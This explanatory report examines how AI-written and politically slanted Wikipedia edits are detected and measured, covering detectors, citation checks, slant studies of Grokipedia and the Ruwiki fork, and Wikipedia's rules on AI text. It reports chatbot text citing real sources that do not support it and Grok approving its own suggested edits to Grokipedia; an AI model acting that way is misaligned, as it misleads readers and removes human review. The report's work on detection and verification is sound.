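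The false alarm rate matters most when AI text is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one human edit in 10,000, about the rate Pangram had on the control web pages, there would be one false alarm among the edits and about 98% of flags would be right. But a rate measured on web pages may not hold for Wikipedia edits, which can be short or full of markup. Wiki Education found that Pangram sometimes wrongly flagged students' bibliographies and outlines, which mix prose with citations, headings and fragments. Its staff turned off alerts for those exercises and changed their software to send Pangram only the prose, as plain text.

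Very few of these flags would identify slanted edits. Suppose that five of the 100 AI edits push a political view and that the detector catches half of them, as it does for the rest. With the 1% false alarm rate, a reviewer would have to read about 149 flagged edits to find two or three slanted ones. Edits that people slanted without AI would be flagged only by mistake. Someone looking for slant would do better to start from a subject or a set of suspect accounts and use a detector as one piece of evidence about how the text was written.

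### Checking a citation step by step

Checking citations takes longer than running a detector, but it produces evidence that other editors can inspect. Suppose an editor adds this sentence to the article on Averton's road charge, citing a university report: "The charge cut traffic in the town centre by 12%, and most residents came to support it."

1. Divide the sentence into separate claims. This one contains a fall in traffic, its size, its location, its cause, and a change in residents' opinions. One footnote may support some of these and not others.
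2. Make sure that the source exists. Search for the title and author before calling it invented, because a mistyped title or dead link can make a real source look fake. An archived copy often settles the question.
3. Find the passage that supports each claim and copy it next to the claim. A source on the right subject isn't enough. If the report contains traffic counts but no survey, nothing in it supports the claim about residents.
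4. Compare the details: names, dates, numbers, qualifications, and who is speaking. The report might give 12% for one street instead of the town centre, or say that traffic fell after the charge without concluding that the charge was the cause.
5. Find out who added the sentence and whether someone changed it later. WikiBlame, a tool that searches old versions of a page, can help. A good footnote may have ended up behind a bad sentence because a later editor, or a chatbot, rewrote the words and left the footnote alone.
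6. If a claim fails, read the same editor's other recent additions. Correct or remove what the sources do not support, and name the sentence and the mismatch on the talk page so that others can check the finding.

The third step catches errors that a glance at the footnotes would miss. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once had an AI-written passage that cited German and French publications. Both existed, but neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different creature. 林 reports that a volunteer has built an AI tool to find such mismatches, though Lebleu cautions that it also makes mistakes. The tool can help editors decide which footnotes to check first, but a person still has to read the sources.

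A claim can also match its source when the source is unreliable. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites. These were among roughly 20,000 sites that the French technology outlet Next had identified as consisting largely of AI-generated text. A reviewer who only compares the claim with the source's text would accept a footnote to such a site, so the check also has to cover who published the source and whether Wikipedia's editors consider it reliable.

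### What Wiki Education found

The most detailed evidence on AI text and its citations comes from Wiki Education, whose programmes bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In 2025 it ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, or just under 6%, and none dated from before ChatGPT's release. About half the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

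They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the 178 flagged articles (about 12) had any. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant-looking sources which did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. A reviewer who checked only whether the sources existed would have passed the great majority of these articles.

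The staff did not read a matching set of unflagged articles, and human editors also cite sources that don't support their claims, so the review does not show how much more often AI text fails. It also covers mostly newcomers, many of them students with a deadline. An experienced editor who gives a model the full text of each source might get far better results. But the failures were so extensive that a flag on a new article is a strong reason to check its sources.

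In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits almost as they made them and emailing those whose text Pangram had flagged. It also added training on what to use chatbots for. Of the 1,406 alerts in that half-year, 314 concerned live articles. Most of the others came from practice pages, where students were choosing a topic or evaluating an existing article. About 5% of participants triggered an alert on a live article, compared with the 25% the organisation had expected from the earlier trend.

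Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of students' contributions, including drafts, fell from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10% by the middle of 2026. The fall began when the warnings did, which suggests that they helped. However, the organisation did not randomly assign students to receive warnings, so other changes in the classroom may have contributed. It also acknowledges that it has no good way to count the AI text that Pangram misses, so part of the fall may reflect students switching to tools whose output Pangram does not recognise rather than giving up chatbots.

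Wiki Education staff remove text flagged as AI-written from live articles and ask the contributor to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. If the contributor can do so, the text may return. Staff do not treat a flag as proof that someone used AI. This approach avoids an argument over authorship, which neither side can usually prove, and makes the person who added the claims verify them. Many instructors came to see the problem when they tried to verify work that students swore they had written themselves.

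The same procedure could settle whether a suspected slanted edit is verifiable, but not whether it is balanced.

### Why slanted text can pass

A citation check examines the sentences in the article, so it can't show what the editor left out or whether each side gets due weight. For example, the Averton sentence about eleven closed shops would pass every step above.

The high failure rate in Wiki Education's review came from new articles, so it gives little assurance that citation checks would catch slant in rewrites that keep footnotes people have already matched to claims. The results for neutral rewriting suggest that detectors are also weakest on this kind of edit. Both checks may therefore miss AI-assisted slant in an established article but flag a student's clumsy, impartial first article.

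A careful citation check still catches some slant, particularly when a rewrite has dropped an attribution or a "may" that the source contains. Reading past the supporting passage takes little extra time and can catch more, because the next paragraph may limit the finding or give the other side's answer. If the article repeatedly uses only the parts of its sources that favour one side, the reviewer has evidence of selective citation that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss.

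Finding sources that the article doesn't cite requires a separate search. This search matters more for AI-assisted work because, as Oliver Wunsch told the Wiki Education panel, chatbots favour free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. An article can quote free sources accurately and still give a one-sided account if the main scholarship is in books.

### Recorded uses of AI to push a view

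There is much less evidence of people using AI to slant Wikipedia than of people using it to write for Wikipedia. Brooks and colleagues come closest to documenting such slanting at scale. They found that the new articles their detectors flagged were often self-promotional or "partial towards a specific viewpoint on controversial topics". One-sided pages and signs of AI writing can therefore occur together, but the study doesn't show whether the writer asked for the slant, the model added it, or the writer would have produced much the same page without help. Promoting a business or a person is also a different problem from ideological editing. The study looked at new pages, where a one-sided account is easier to notice than a series of small changes to an old page.

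AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one, also edited Wikipedia in 2026. One operated the account TomWikiAssist. In October, Wikimedia described edits by OpenAI agents, almost all of which were tests.

A fragment of a chatbot's reply left in an article is better evidence that an editor used AI than a detector score is. Comparing versions across many of the editor's contributions can then show whether the changes favour one side. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the editor's messages or an admission.

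The small number of recorded cases is only weak evidence that such editing is rare. Volunteers mostly find AI text by its clumsiness, its false citations or how fast someone posts it. An editor who used AI to make a few careful changes a week, with sound footnotes, would show none of these signs.

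## Measuring slant across an encyclopedia

A reviewer can easily miss one careful slanted edit, but hundreds of edits in the same direction should shift the average slant of the articles they touch. To measure this shift, a researcher has to choose the articles and a baseline, score the text for slant, check the scores, compare them over time or between encyclopedias, and rule out other explanations. Studies that make these choices differently can reach different conclusions about the same encyclopedia.

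### Choosing articles and a baseline

A researcher who picks articles because they look slanted will find slant. Rozado (2024) reduced this risk in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* by taking most of the names to study from existing lists, such as the members of the 117th US Congress. But a fixed rule can also produce an unrepresentative sample. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) started with English Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and compared 17,790 of them with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes. Heavily edited articles are often controversial and closely watched, so the results may not hold for obscure articles, where slant is more likely to survive.

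Comparing two articles on the same subject removes differences that come from the subject itself, but it leaves out every subject that only one encyclopedia covers. Johnson and colleagues cite research on US politics in English Wikipedia that traced slant in the topic area mostly to missing articles, which a study of matched pairs cannot detect. The matched articles may also be unusual. Those on serving members of Congress, for example, fall under Wikipedia's stricter rules for biographies of living people.

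The choice of baseline matters as much for a whole encyclopedia as it did for the Averton article. Researchers have compared Wikipedia's treatment of the left with its treatment of the right, Wikipedia with another encyclopedia, and a copy of Wikipedia with the original. Johnson and colleagues stress that no neutral body of text exists to compare against. If two encyclopedias differ, either or both may be slanted, and many of Wikipedia's rivals deliberately follow different policies, so differences are expected. Comparing an article with its own sources is closer to Wikipedia's rule, but misses sources that the editors ignored.

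### Sentiment near political names

Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested whether English Wikipedia is equally favourable to the left and the right. The study used 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and a copy of the encyclopedia from October 2022. For each term, it took up to about 200 paragraphs that mentioned the term and used GPT-3.5 to label the sentiment towards it as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). A senator with 50 positive, 120 neutral and 30 negative mentions would average 0.10.

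Names on the right had lower averages than names on the left among recent US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news organisations. The same was true of Western prime ministers. Rozado calls the tendency "mild to moderate". British MPs and American think tanks showed no meaningful gap.

Rozado gave the scorer an easy test of 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", and it scored them as expected. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a Signpost review of the study, Bayer (2024) points out that Rozado did not compare the labels on political paragraphs with human experts' judgement. Some of the labels look wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 found positive sentiment towards the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, in a paragraph that only gives its location, mission and founders. Such errors would cancel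 out if they were equally common on both sides, but Rozado did not test whether they are.

Sentiment scores also reflect both what happened and how an article describes it. Johnson and colleagues note that sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a plainly worded sentence about bad news, such as a politician's conviction for fraud, from hostile wording about a harmless event. Rozado tried to limit this problem by asking for the attitude towards the named person. Even so, if one party had more scandals, or reliable sources criticised it more, articles that followed Wikipedia's rules would show a gap in sentiment. Bayer compares this with the list of winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize. The list is 97% male because 97% of the winners are men.

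Dividing people into left and right is also a problem. Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations are American, although English Wikipedia has readers and editors around the world. Among the Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average sentiment and Scott Morrison one of the two most positive, yet both led Australia's centre-right Liberal Party. Rozado's results are fairly good evidence that a gap in sentiment existed in 2022, since it appeared in many separate lists, but weak evidence that Wikipedia's editors caused it.

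### Partisan phrases and cited sources

Another method counts phrases that one party prefers. American Republicans tend to say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax", so an article that uses the first phrase gets a more Republican score. Because the phrases need not be emotional, the method can catch slant that sentiment analysis misses. But it works only on topics that have such phrases. In one well-known study that Johnson and colleagues describe, 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on US politics contained none of the phrases it counted.

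Researchers can also score an article by the politics of the news outlets it cites. *Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias* (Bayer, 2023) reviews a study by Yang and Colavizza that found a liberal lean in English Wikipedia's choice of news sources. They had data on 29 million citations but could assign a political score to only 16.6% of them. The score also applies to the whole outlet, though a left-leaning newspaper may publish a balanced report or a conservative columnist. A Wikipedia article might also cite an outlet to correct it.

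Neither method would detect the slant in the sentence about eleven closed shops in Averton. The sentence contains no partisan phrase, it cites a local newspaper that probably isn't on any list of political ratings, and its slant comes from a figure it leaves out.

### Training a program to recognise non-neutral edits

In *Assessing the Neutrality of Edits on Wikipedia*, Porios, Guerin and Schneier (2024) tried to score each edit instead of each article. They collected 21,530 edits to 53 articles related to the war in Gaza and nine randomly chosen ones. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of these edits by hand as making the article more neutral, less neutral, or neither. They trained a classifier on 250 of the labelled edits and tested it on the other 50. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to label all 300 from the changed text alone.

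The classifier scored 69% on the weighted F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed edits and false alarms, and GPT-4 scored 67%. A program that labelled every edit as not affecting neutrality would score about 68% while finding no slanted edits, because about 78% of the 300 edits did not affect neutrality. GPT-4's errors show how hard the task is. The researchers judged that 25 edits had made an article less neutral, and GPT-4 found nine of them. It also wrongly flagged 31 others, including 11 that the researchers thought had made the article *more* neutral.

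Besides the text, the classifier's inputs included the username, whether the editor was logged in, the timing of earlier edits, and another program's estimate of how likely the edit was to be reverted. These inputs may improve predictions, but they could also make the classifier more likely to flag newcomers' edits and to miss slanted edits from established accounts. Porios and colleagues present the study as work in progress. They planned to label another 700 edits and to tune the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, even if it missed some bad edits, because they wanted it to prompt discussions on talk pages.

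Classifiers trained on Wikipedia's edits can judge tone in Wikipedia articles well, according to Johnson and colleagues. They are less suitable for comparing Wikipedia with newspapers or textbooks, because ordinary differences in style may look like bias. A classifier also learns the baseline of whoever labelled its examples, and Porios and colleagues used examples labelled by two people.

### Grokipedia and its differences from Wikipedia

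xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk accuses of left-wing bias. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report that the site grew from about 885,000 articles at launch to more than six million by August 2026. Readers can suggest changes but cannot edit an article themselves, and Grok decides which suggestions to accept. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes a growing share of suggestions that came from Grok itself, so the same model proposed and approved them.

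Anyone measuring slant in Grokipedia needs to know the date of each article copy they use. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, and no changes to articles or decisions on suggestions after 24 April. The site's log is also unreliable. After the rewrite, it showed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even though some of the articles still contained the suggested text. Researchers therefore have to save their own dated copies, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did for *What did Elon change?* (2025) when they collected 883,858 articles, almost all of those online at launch.

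Yasseri and Mohammadi found that the early articles fell into two distinct groups, one close to Wikipedia's versions and the other sharply different. The close matches cited sources with much the same political lean as Wikipedia's. The others tended to cite sources further to the right, though they still relied mostly on left-leaning outlets. Averaging all the articles together would have made this shift look smaller.

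In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), Koch and Posztos compared biographies of American politicians in Wikipedia and Grokipedia in February and November 2026. They used a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. For example, both encyclopedias report that Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed a law banning abortion once a heartbeat can be detected, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier estimated the probability that a supporter of conservatives wrote the sentence as almost zero for Wikipedia's version and almost one for Grokipedia's.

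In February, Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared the biographies with a left–right score based on their votes. In both encyclopedias, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the effect was about twice as strong in Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies were further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative ones, with a smaller overall shift to the right. This pattern suggests something more complicated than a preference for one party. One possible explanation is that Grok writes about each politician the way that politician's supporters would.

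The classifier cannot distinguish between taking a side and describing one. DeWine is in fact a longstanding opponent of abortion, and an encyclopedia with more text about politicians' positions would get more extreme scores even if it contained no opinions. Koch and Posztos found a similar ratio among the pairs of articles closest in length, so longer articles are unlikely to explain the result. They did not compare how much of each article dealt with political positions.

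### Four language models as judges

Sentiment scores and sentence classifiers measure small pieces of text. A language model can assess the balance of a whole article, but its assessment of anything the article omits depends on its training. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) used this method in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* on articles about ministers and other members of government from 145 countries.

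The researchers started with 9,752 people who had served between 2016 and 2023. To place them politically, they gave each person their party's ratings on nine dimensions from V-Party, a database in which experts rate parties' positions. They could do this for 6,846 people, but most lacked an article in at least one of the encyclopedias. After removing very short articles, incomplete records and likely cases of mistaken identity, they had 1,394 matched pairs. The articles date from 26 March 2026, shortly after Grokipedia's mass rewrite.

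Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok-4 then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 meaning neutral. Their prompt defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy. The bias scores in this table ignore direction, so ratings of −1 and +1 both count as 1.

| Judge | Wikipedia: rated neutral | Grokipedia: rated neutral | Wikipedia: average bias | Grokipedia: average bias |
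|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

All four judges found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which has the same developer as Grokipedia. Overall, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased in either direction.

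Vlahos and colleagues next asked which politicians each encyclopedia favoured. They used regression, which estimates how the rating changes with one dimension while the other eight stay the same. Each number below is the change in rating for a party one standard deviation higher on that dimension, a moderately large difference between parties. An asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain.

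| Party position | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | −0.005 | +0.221* |
| Supports democratic norms and free elections | +0.038 | +0.119* |
| Supports LGBT equality | +0.077* | −0.095* |
| Supports women's equality at work | +0.005 | −0.050* |
| Open to immigration | +0.036* | +0.026 |
| Rejects the cultural superiority of one group | −0.024 | −0.047* |
| Avoids populist rhetoric | −0.025 | −0.066* |
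| Avoids religious arguments in politics | −0.041 | −0.040 |
| Avoids buying votes with targeted benefits | −0.026 | +0.023 |

The largest effect by far is Grokipedia's more favourable treatment of politicians from economically right-wing parties. Grokipedia's treatment of two politicians whose parties are two standard deviations apart on economics would differ by about 0.44, nearly half the distance between "neutral" and "somewhat biased". Wikipedia shows no such effect, though it is slightly more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration. Grokipedia is less favourable to those whose parties support LGBT equality. It also treats parties committed to democratic norms favourably, which does not fit a simple left–right account.

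Vlahos and colleagues conclude that both encyclopedias favour politicians overall. This is clearer for Grokipedia. Based on their estimates, averaged over the four judges, a politician with average scores on all nine dimensions would get about +0.19 in Grokipedia and +0.03 in Wikipedia. Leaving Claude out of the average would make Wikipedia's figure slightly negative.

Vlahos and colleagues, like Koch and Posztos, found that a politician's ideology made more difference in Grokipedia, but the two studies measured different things. The first rated whether an article favours its subject, while the second scored which side its author seems to support. A flattering biography of a conservative and a hostile one of a liberal would get opposite ratings in the first study and similar scores in the second.

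### Checking the judges

An AI judge with a political slant could rate articles that share its slant as neutral. To address this, Vlahos and colleagues took the ideology ratings from human experts, so that the judges did not also decide who counted as right-wing. They chose models from different companies and countries, whose political leanings differed, according to earlier research. In the regression for each encyclopedia, they also adjusted for how strict each judge was, since Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%.

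Comparing matched articles removes another part of the judge's bias. Suppose a judge rates every article about a right-wing politician 0.3 too high. If the fair ratings for a pair are −0.2 in Wikipedia and +0.2 in Grokipedia, the judge gives +0.1 and +0.5. Both ratings are wrong, but the difference is still 0.4. This works only if the judge's error is the same for both articles.

The prompt's definition came from Wikipedia's policy, so it might have favoured Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition, and 86% of the labels stayed the same. But the judges were probably trained on Wikipedia and may associate its style with neutrality even without the definition. All four could share this bias, and using more models would not remove it.

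Grok's rating is some evidence against simple favouritism, since a model that favoured its own writing would have rated Grokipedia better. But Grok also found the smallest gap between the two encyclopedias, which could mean that it scored Grokipedia too generously or was just less sensitive to differences.

Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether human raters would agree with the models, which is the main missing check. All four models gave the same rating only 24% of the time, though they rarely disagreed about the direction of a bias. In a stronger test, people with different politics would rate a few hundred of the article pairs without knowing which encyclopedia each article came from. Researchers could then see whether the gap remains and whether conservative and liberal raters both find it.

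### What Ruwiki changed

Ruwiki is a fork of Russian Wikipedia, a copy that its owners edit separately. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched it in June 2023, and its editors altered articles to comply with Russian law. A fork gives researchers an unusually clear baseline because they can compare each altered article with the version it came from.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, used the identification numbers that wiki software gives to every saved version. A Ruwiki page was an unchanged copy if its latest version also appeared in Russian Wikipedia's history; otherwise, Ruwiki's editors had changed it. The researchers compared each changed page with the last version that both sites shared, so they did not mistake later edits on Russian Wikipedia for changes by Ruwiki.

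Researchers checked 1,925,452 pages in 2023 and found that Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%. Another 17,745 were missing or inaccessible. A little over half of the changed pages had differences in the text, and the rest differed only in elements such as references, categories, images or formatting. The study did not cover articles that Ruwiki's editors had written from scratch.

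The researchers sorted the changes to 30,599 of these pages into groups:

| Kind of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Assigning occupied Ukrainian territory to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updating page templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
| Adding labels on places and cultural topics, including 18+ warnings | 11.8% |
| Changing terms for the war, such as removing "invasion" | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that tell editors to take care | 10.4% |
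| Rewording or removing information about sanctions | 8.2% |
| Adding tags about Russian law to articles on medicines | 5.3% |
| Changing material on LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other changes | 10.2% |

Some edits changed very little text. One changed the location of a bay in the Dnipro delta from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to the "Kherson region of Russia". Another article had said that Vladimir Samokish was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's version still said, accurately, that he was under sanctions, but omitted the reason.

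About 44% of the changes concern territory, sanctions or terms for the war. Many of the others are routine, and at least one only corrected the broadcast times of a television quiz show. The figure of 33,664 altered pages therefore overstates the number of slanted ones.

The study does not report that Ruwiki's editors used AI to make these changes. Some of the tags and notices seem to have come from automated edits, which need no language model. The editors worked mostly during office hours, which suggests that some were paid, though their location could also explain the pattern. The researchers themselves used GPT-4o-mini to summarise the edits, name the groups and correct the sorting. They also used it to check the result, and it rated 92% of the edits as fitting their final group. Because the same model did much of the sorting and all of the checking, that figure measures its consistency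 more than its accuracy. Ruwiki is evidence of organised editing, and the study shows how to measure such editing when the original text is available.

The changed pages were only 1.75% of the total but drew about 14% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. If each had moved by 0.20 on a slant score and no other page had moved, the average page would have moved by only 0.0035, too little for most studies to detect. Weighting pages by readership would raise the average shift to about 0.028, eight times as much. A study that finds no slant on average may therefore have missed a strong slant in a few popular articles.

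### A before-and-after comparison

Most slanted edits are to Wikipedia itself, where thousands of other people are also editing, so a researcher has to separate the effect of the suspected edits from that of other changes. Suppose several linked accounts have edited 100 articles about road charges in different towns, and each article is scored from −1 (entirely critical of the charge) to +1 (entirely favourable). The researcher matches each article with one that the accounts never edited, on the same kind of subject and with a similar length, readership and starting score. Other editors worked on both groups.

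| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles the accounts edited | 0.10 | 0.24 | +0.14 |
| Matched articles they did not edit | 0.11 | 0.15 | +0.04 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.10 |

The edited articles became more favourable by 0.14. The matched articles also became more favourable, by 0.04, perhaps because new research found that road charges work. If the edited articles would have changed by the same amount without the accounts' edits, the accounts did not cause 0.04 of the change, which leaves 0.10 to explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

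Researchers should score all the versions with the same program, because a newer model may judge the same text differently. Koch and Posztos fixed the version of their classifier for this reason. They measured slant before and after Grokipedia's mass rewrite, and the average shift for the same Republicans hardly changed, from 0.126 to 0.125. Johnson and colleagues recommend measuring trends over time, because a single date may catch an article in the middle of a dispute. Measuring on several dates also helps to distinguish an edit that lasted seconds from one that readers saw for months.

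### Ruling out other causes

The remaining 0.10 could be due to chance, so it is not yet evidence that the accounts slanted the articles. If the changes in individual articles typically vary by about 0.30, then with 100 articles in each group the plausible range for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. With 25 articles in each group, it would run from about −0.07 to 0.27, which includes no effect.

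The accounts may also have chosen articles that were already changing. To check, the researcher can score both groups at several dates before the accounts began editing. If the edited articles were already becoming favourable faster than the others, the comparison overstates the accounts' effect.

Outside events can affect one group more than the other. For example, the towns whose articles the accounts edited might have published good traffic results that year, which would justify more favourable articles. Elections cause similar problems in articles about politicians. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) looked for points at which the pattern of editing on US politicians' pages changed during the 2024 presidential campaign, and read more than 1,700 edits by hand. A researcher who suspects manipulation during a campaign should compare the candidates'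 pages with those of other candidates in equally close races, since a retired politician's page would not attract the same attention.

Koch and Posztos tested whether Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk supported. They compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political organisation had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies had shifted to the right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference was small enough to be chance, and the test could rule out a large extra shift but not a small one.

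Other editors may have caused the change in articles that the accounts edited only slightly. The researcher can use the revision history to remove the accounts' surviving changes and score the articles again. If the average falls from 0.24 to about 0.14, the accounts' edits explain the whole 0.10 difference. If it stays near 0.24, other editors caused most of it.

None of this shows whether the accounts used AI. Comparing articles before and after ChatGPT's release wouldn't show it either, because the news, Wikipedia's rules and its editors all changed over the same period. A researcher with separate evidence that particular edits were made with AI could compare them with unassisted edits to similar articles. The classifier also needs to be checked, because it might mistake the more confident tone of AI-edited text for support for one side. Scoring articles before and after a model corrects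 only their grammar would show how much of the score comes from style.

### Why an average can't identify a slanted edit

A scorer can measure the average slant of thousands of articles even if its score for any one of them is nearly useless. Suppose its score for an article is typically wrong by 0.30 in a random direction. Across 100 articles the errors mostly cancel, and the average is wrong by only about 0.03. For a single article the error is 0.30, three times the size of the effect in the road-charge example. The same problem appeared with real edits in Porios and colleagues' test, where 31 of the 40 edits that GPT-4 flagged as less neutral were false alarms by the researchers' labels.

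The average also doesn't show how the slant is distributed. A difference of 0.10 could mean that all 100 articles moved by 0.10, or that 20 moved by 0.50 and the other 80 did not move. In the second case, a reviewer who treated every edit by the accounts as slanted would be wrong about most of the articles. Likewise, the finding that Grokipedia favours economically right-wing politicians doesn't show that its article on any particular one is too positive, because that politician may have had an unusually successful career.

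A reviewer can use the scores to choose which articles to read first, ideally those that changed most or on which different scoring methods agree. The reviewer then has to check the individual edits. Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to report findings at this level of detail, with the exact wording and a link to the version that contains it, because editors can do little with a claim that a whole topic is biased.

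## Restricting and removing suspect edits

Editors who suspect a passage can remove it quickly, which saves volunteers' time but destroys some good work, or they can check every sentence to keep what is good, which takes so long that volunteers may never reach most of the text. In 2025 and 2026 English Wikipedia's editors adopted several rules that make it quicker to remove AI-written text. These rules help much less against slant, because they mostly depend on how someone produced the text and whether its sources support it.

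### The choices and their costs

Suppose a reviewer suspects that one person used a chatbot for 60 edits to articles about Averton. The reviewer and other editors could respond in several ways:

| Response | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a warning tag on each article | A minute or so per article | Readers still see the text, and nobody may ever deal with the tag |
| Check each claim against its source | Often an hour or more per article | The check misses slant, and bad text stays up in the meantime |
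| Revert the edits | Seconds for a recent edit, far longer for an old one | Good sentences go too, and an older slant may return |
| Delete a page | Usually a week of discussion | Readers lose an article that someone could have repaired |
| Restrict or block the editor | Gathering evidence and hearing appeals | The editor may be innocent, and past edits stay in place |
| Remove everything the editor added | Little per edit, once others agree | One mistaken finding can wipe out years of good work |

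Tagging an article adds it to a public list of articles suspected of containing AI text. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide tells editors to remove any citation to a source that does not exist, along with the content it supports. It also tells them to replace questionable sources or cut the content that relies on them, and to check that the remaining text summarises its sources accurately. If a page is worth keeping but most of it came from a chatbot, editors can rewrite it or cut it to a stub, a very short article that others can expand.

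Edits get harder to revert over time because the software can undo an old edit automatically only if nobody has since changed the same lines. After eight months of small edits to the Averton article, a reviewer would have to restore much of the lost criticism by hand.

### English Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete some AI-written articles at once, under a rule called G15. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that if people can generate bogus content quickly, Wikipedia needs a way to delete it "just as quickly".

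The rule covered articles with leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The rule's drafters took such phrases as a sign that the person had not even proofread the text, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. The rule also covered articles that cited invented or irrelevant papers. Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media story gives the example of beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

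On 24 November 2025 editors adopted a one-line guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It did not mention changes to existing articles. Many editors saw it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

On 20 March 2026 they replaced it, by 44 votes to 2, with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Complaints about AI text had been taking up more and more of administrators' time, and an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* described colleagues as "being overwhelmed". Lebleu, who proposed the ban, told Adair that an AI agent could do far more damage than a person using a chatbot because it can "run wild 24 hours per day". David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the ban but thought it too lenient.

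The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing and may accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models first called these changes "refinements". By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it, the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits". Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition. Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation lets them keep the raw output on a personal or draft page while they work on it, with a tag requesting review by someone skilled in both languages.

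By June 2026 editors could also remove AI text without reading it. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content applies to people whom other editors have found to have a history of AI use, and sets these conditions:

1. The person is blocked for AI use, is inactive (no more than five article edits in the past 30 days), or admits using AI and agrees to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors at a public noticeboard must have agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate.
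2. Anyone who is blocked has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion of the block is under way.
3. The contributions match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely AI-generated. This requires working out when the person started using AI. Edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify.

If the conditions hold, any editor may revert the person's changes to existing pages. If the person is the only significant contributor to a page, an editor may propose deleting it. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks the conditions and deletes the page. Whoever removes the text should link to the discussion justifying the removal and invite others to restore anything worth keeping.

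*Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reported that in August 2026 editors widened the rule on immediate deletion to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added technical signs that count as proof. The decision left some doubt about how the rule applies to computer code that editors write for Wikipedia.

### Who has to do the checking

Presumptive removal reverses the usual rule that anyone who wants to remove a sourced statement must name a specific problem with it. Editors can remove the text without naming one, and anyone who wants to restore it must check that the sources are reliable and support it. They must also correct the tone, resolve any copyright problems and decide whether the material deserves its space in the article.

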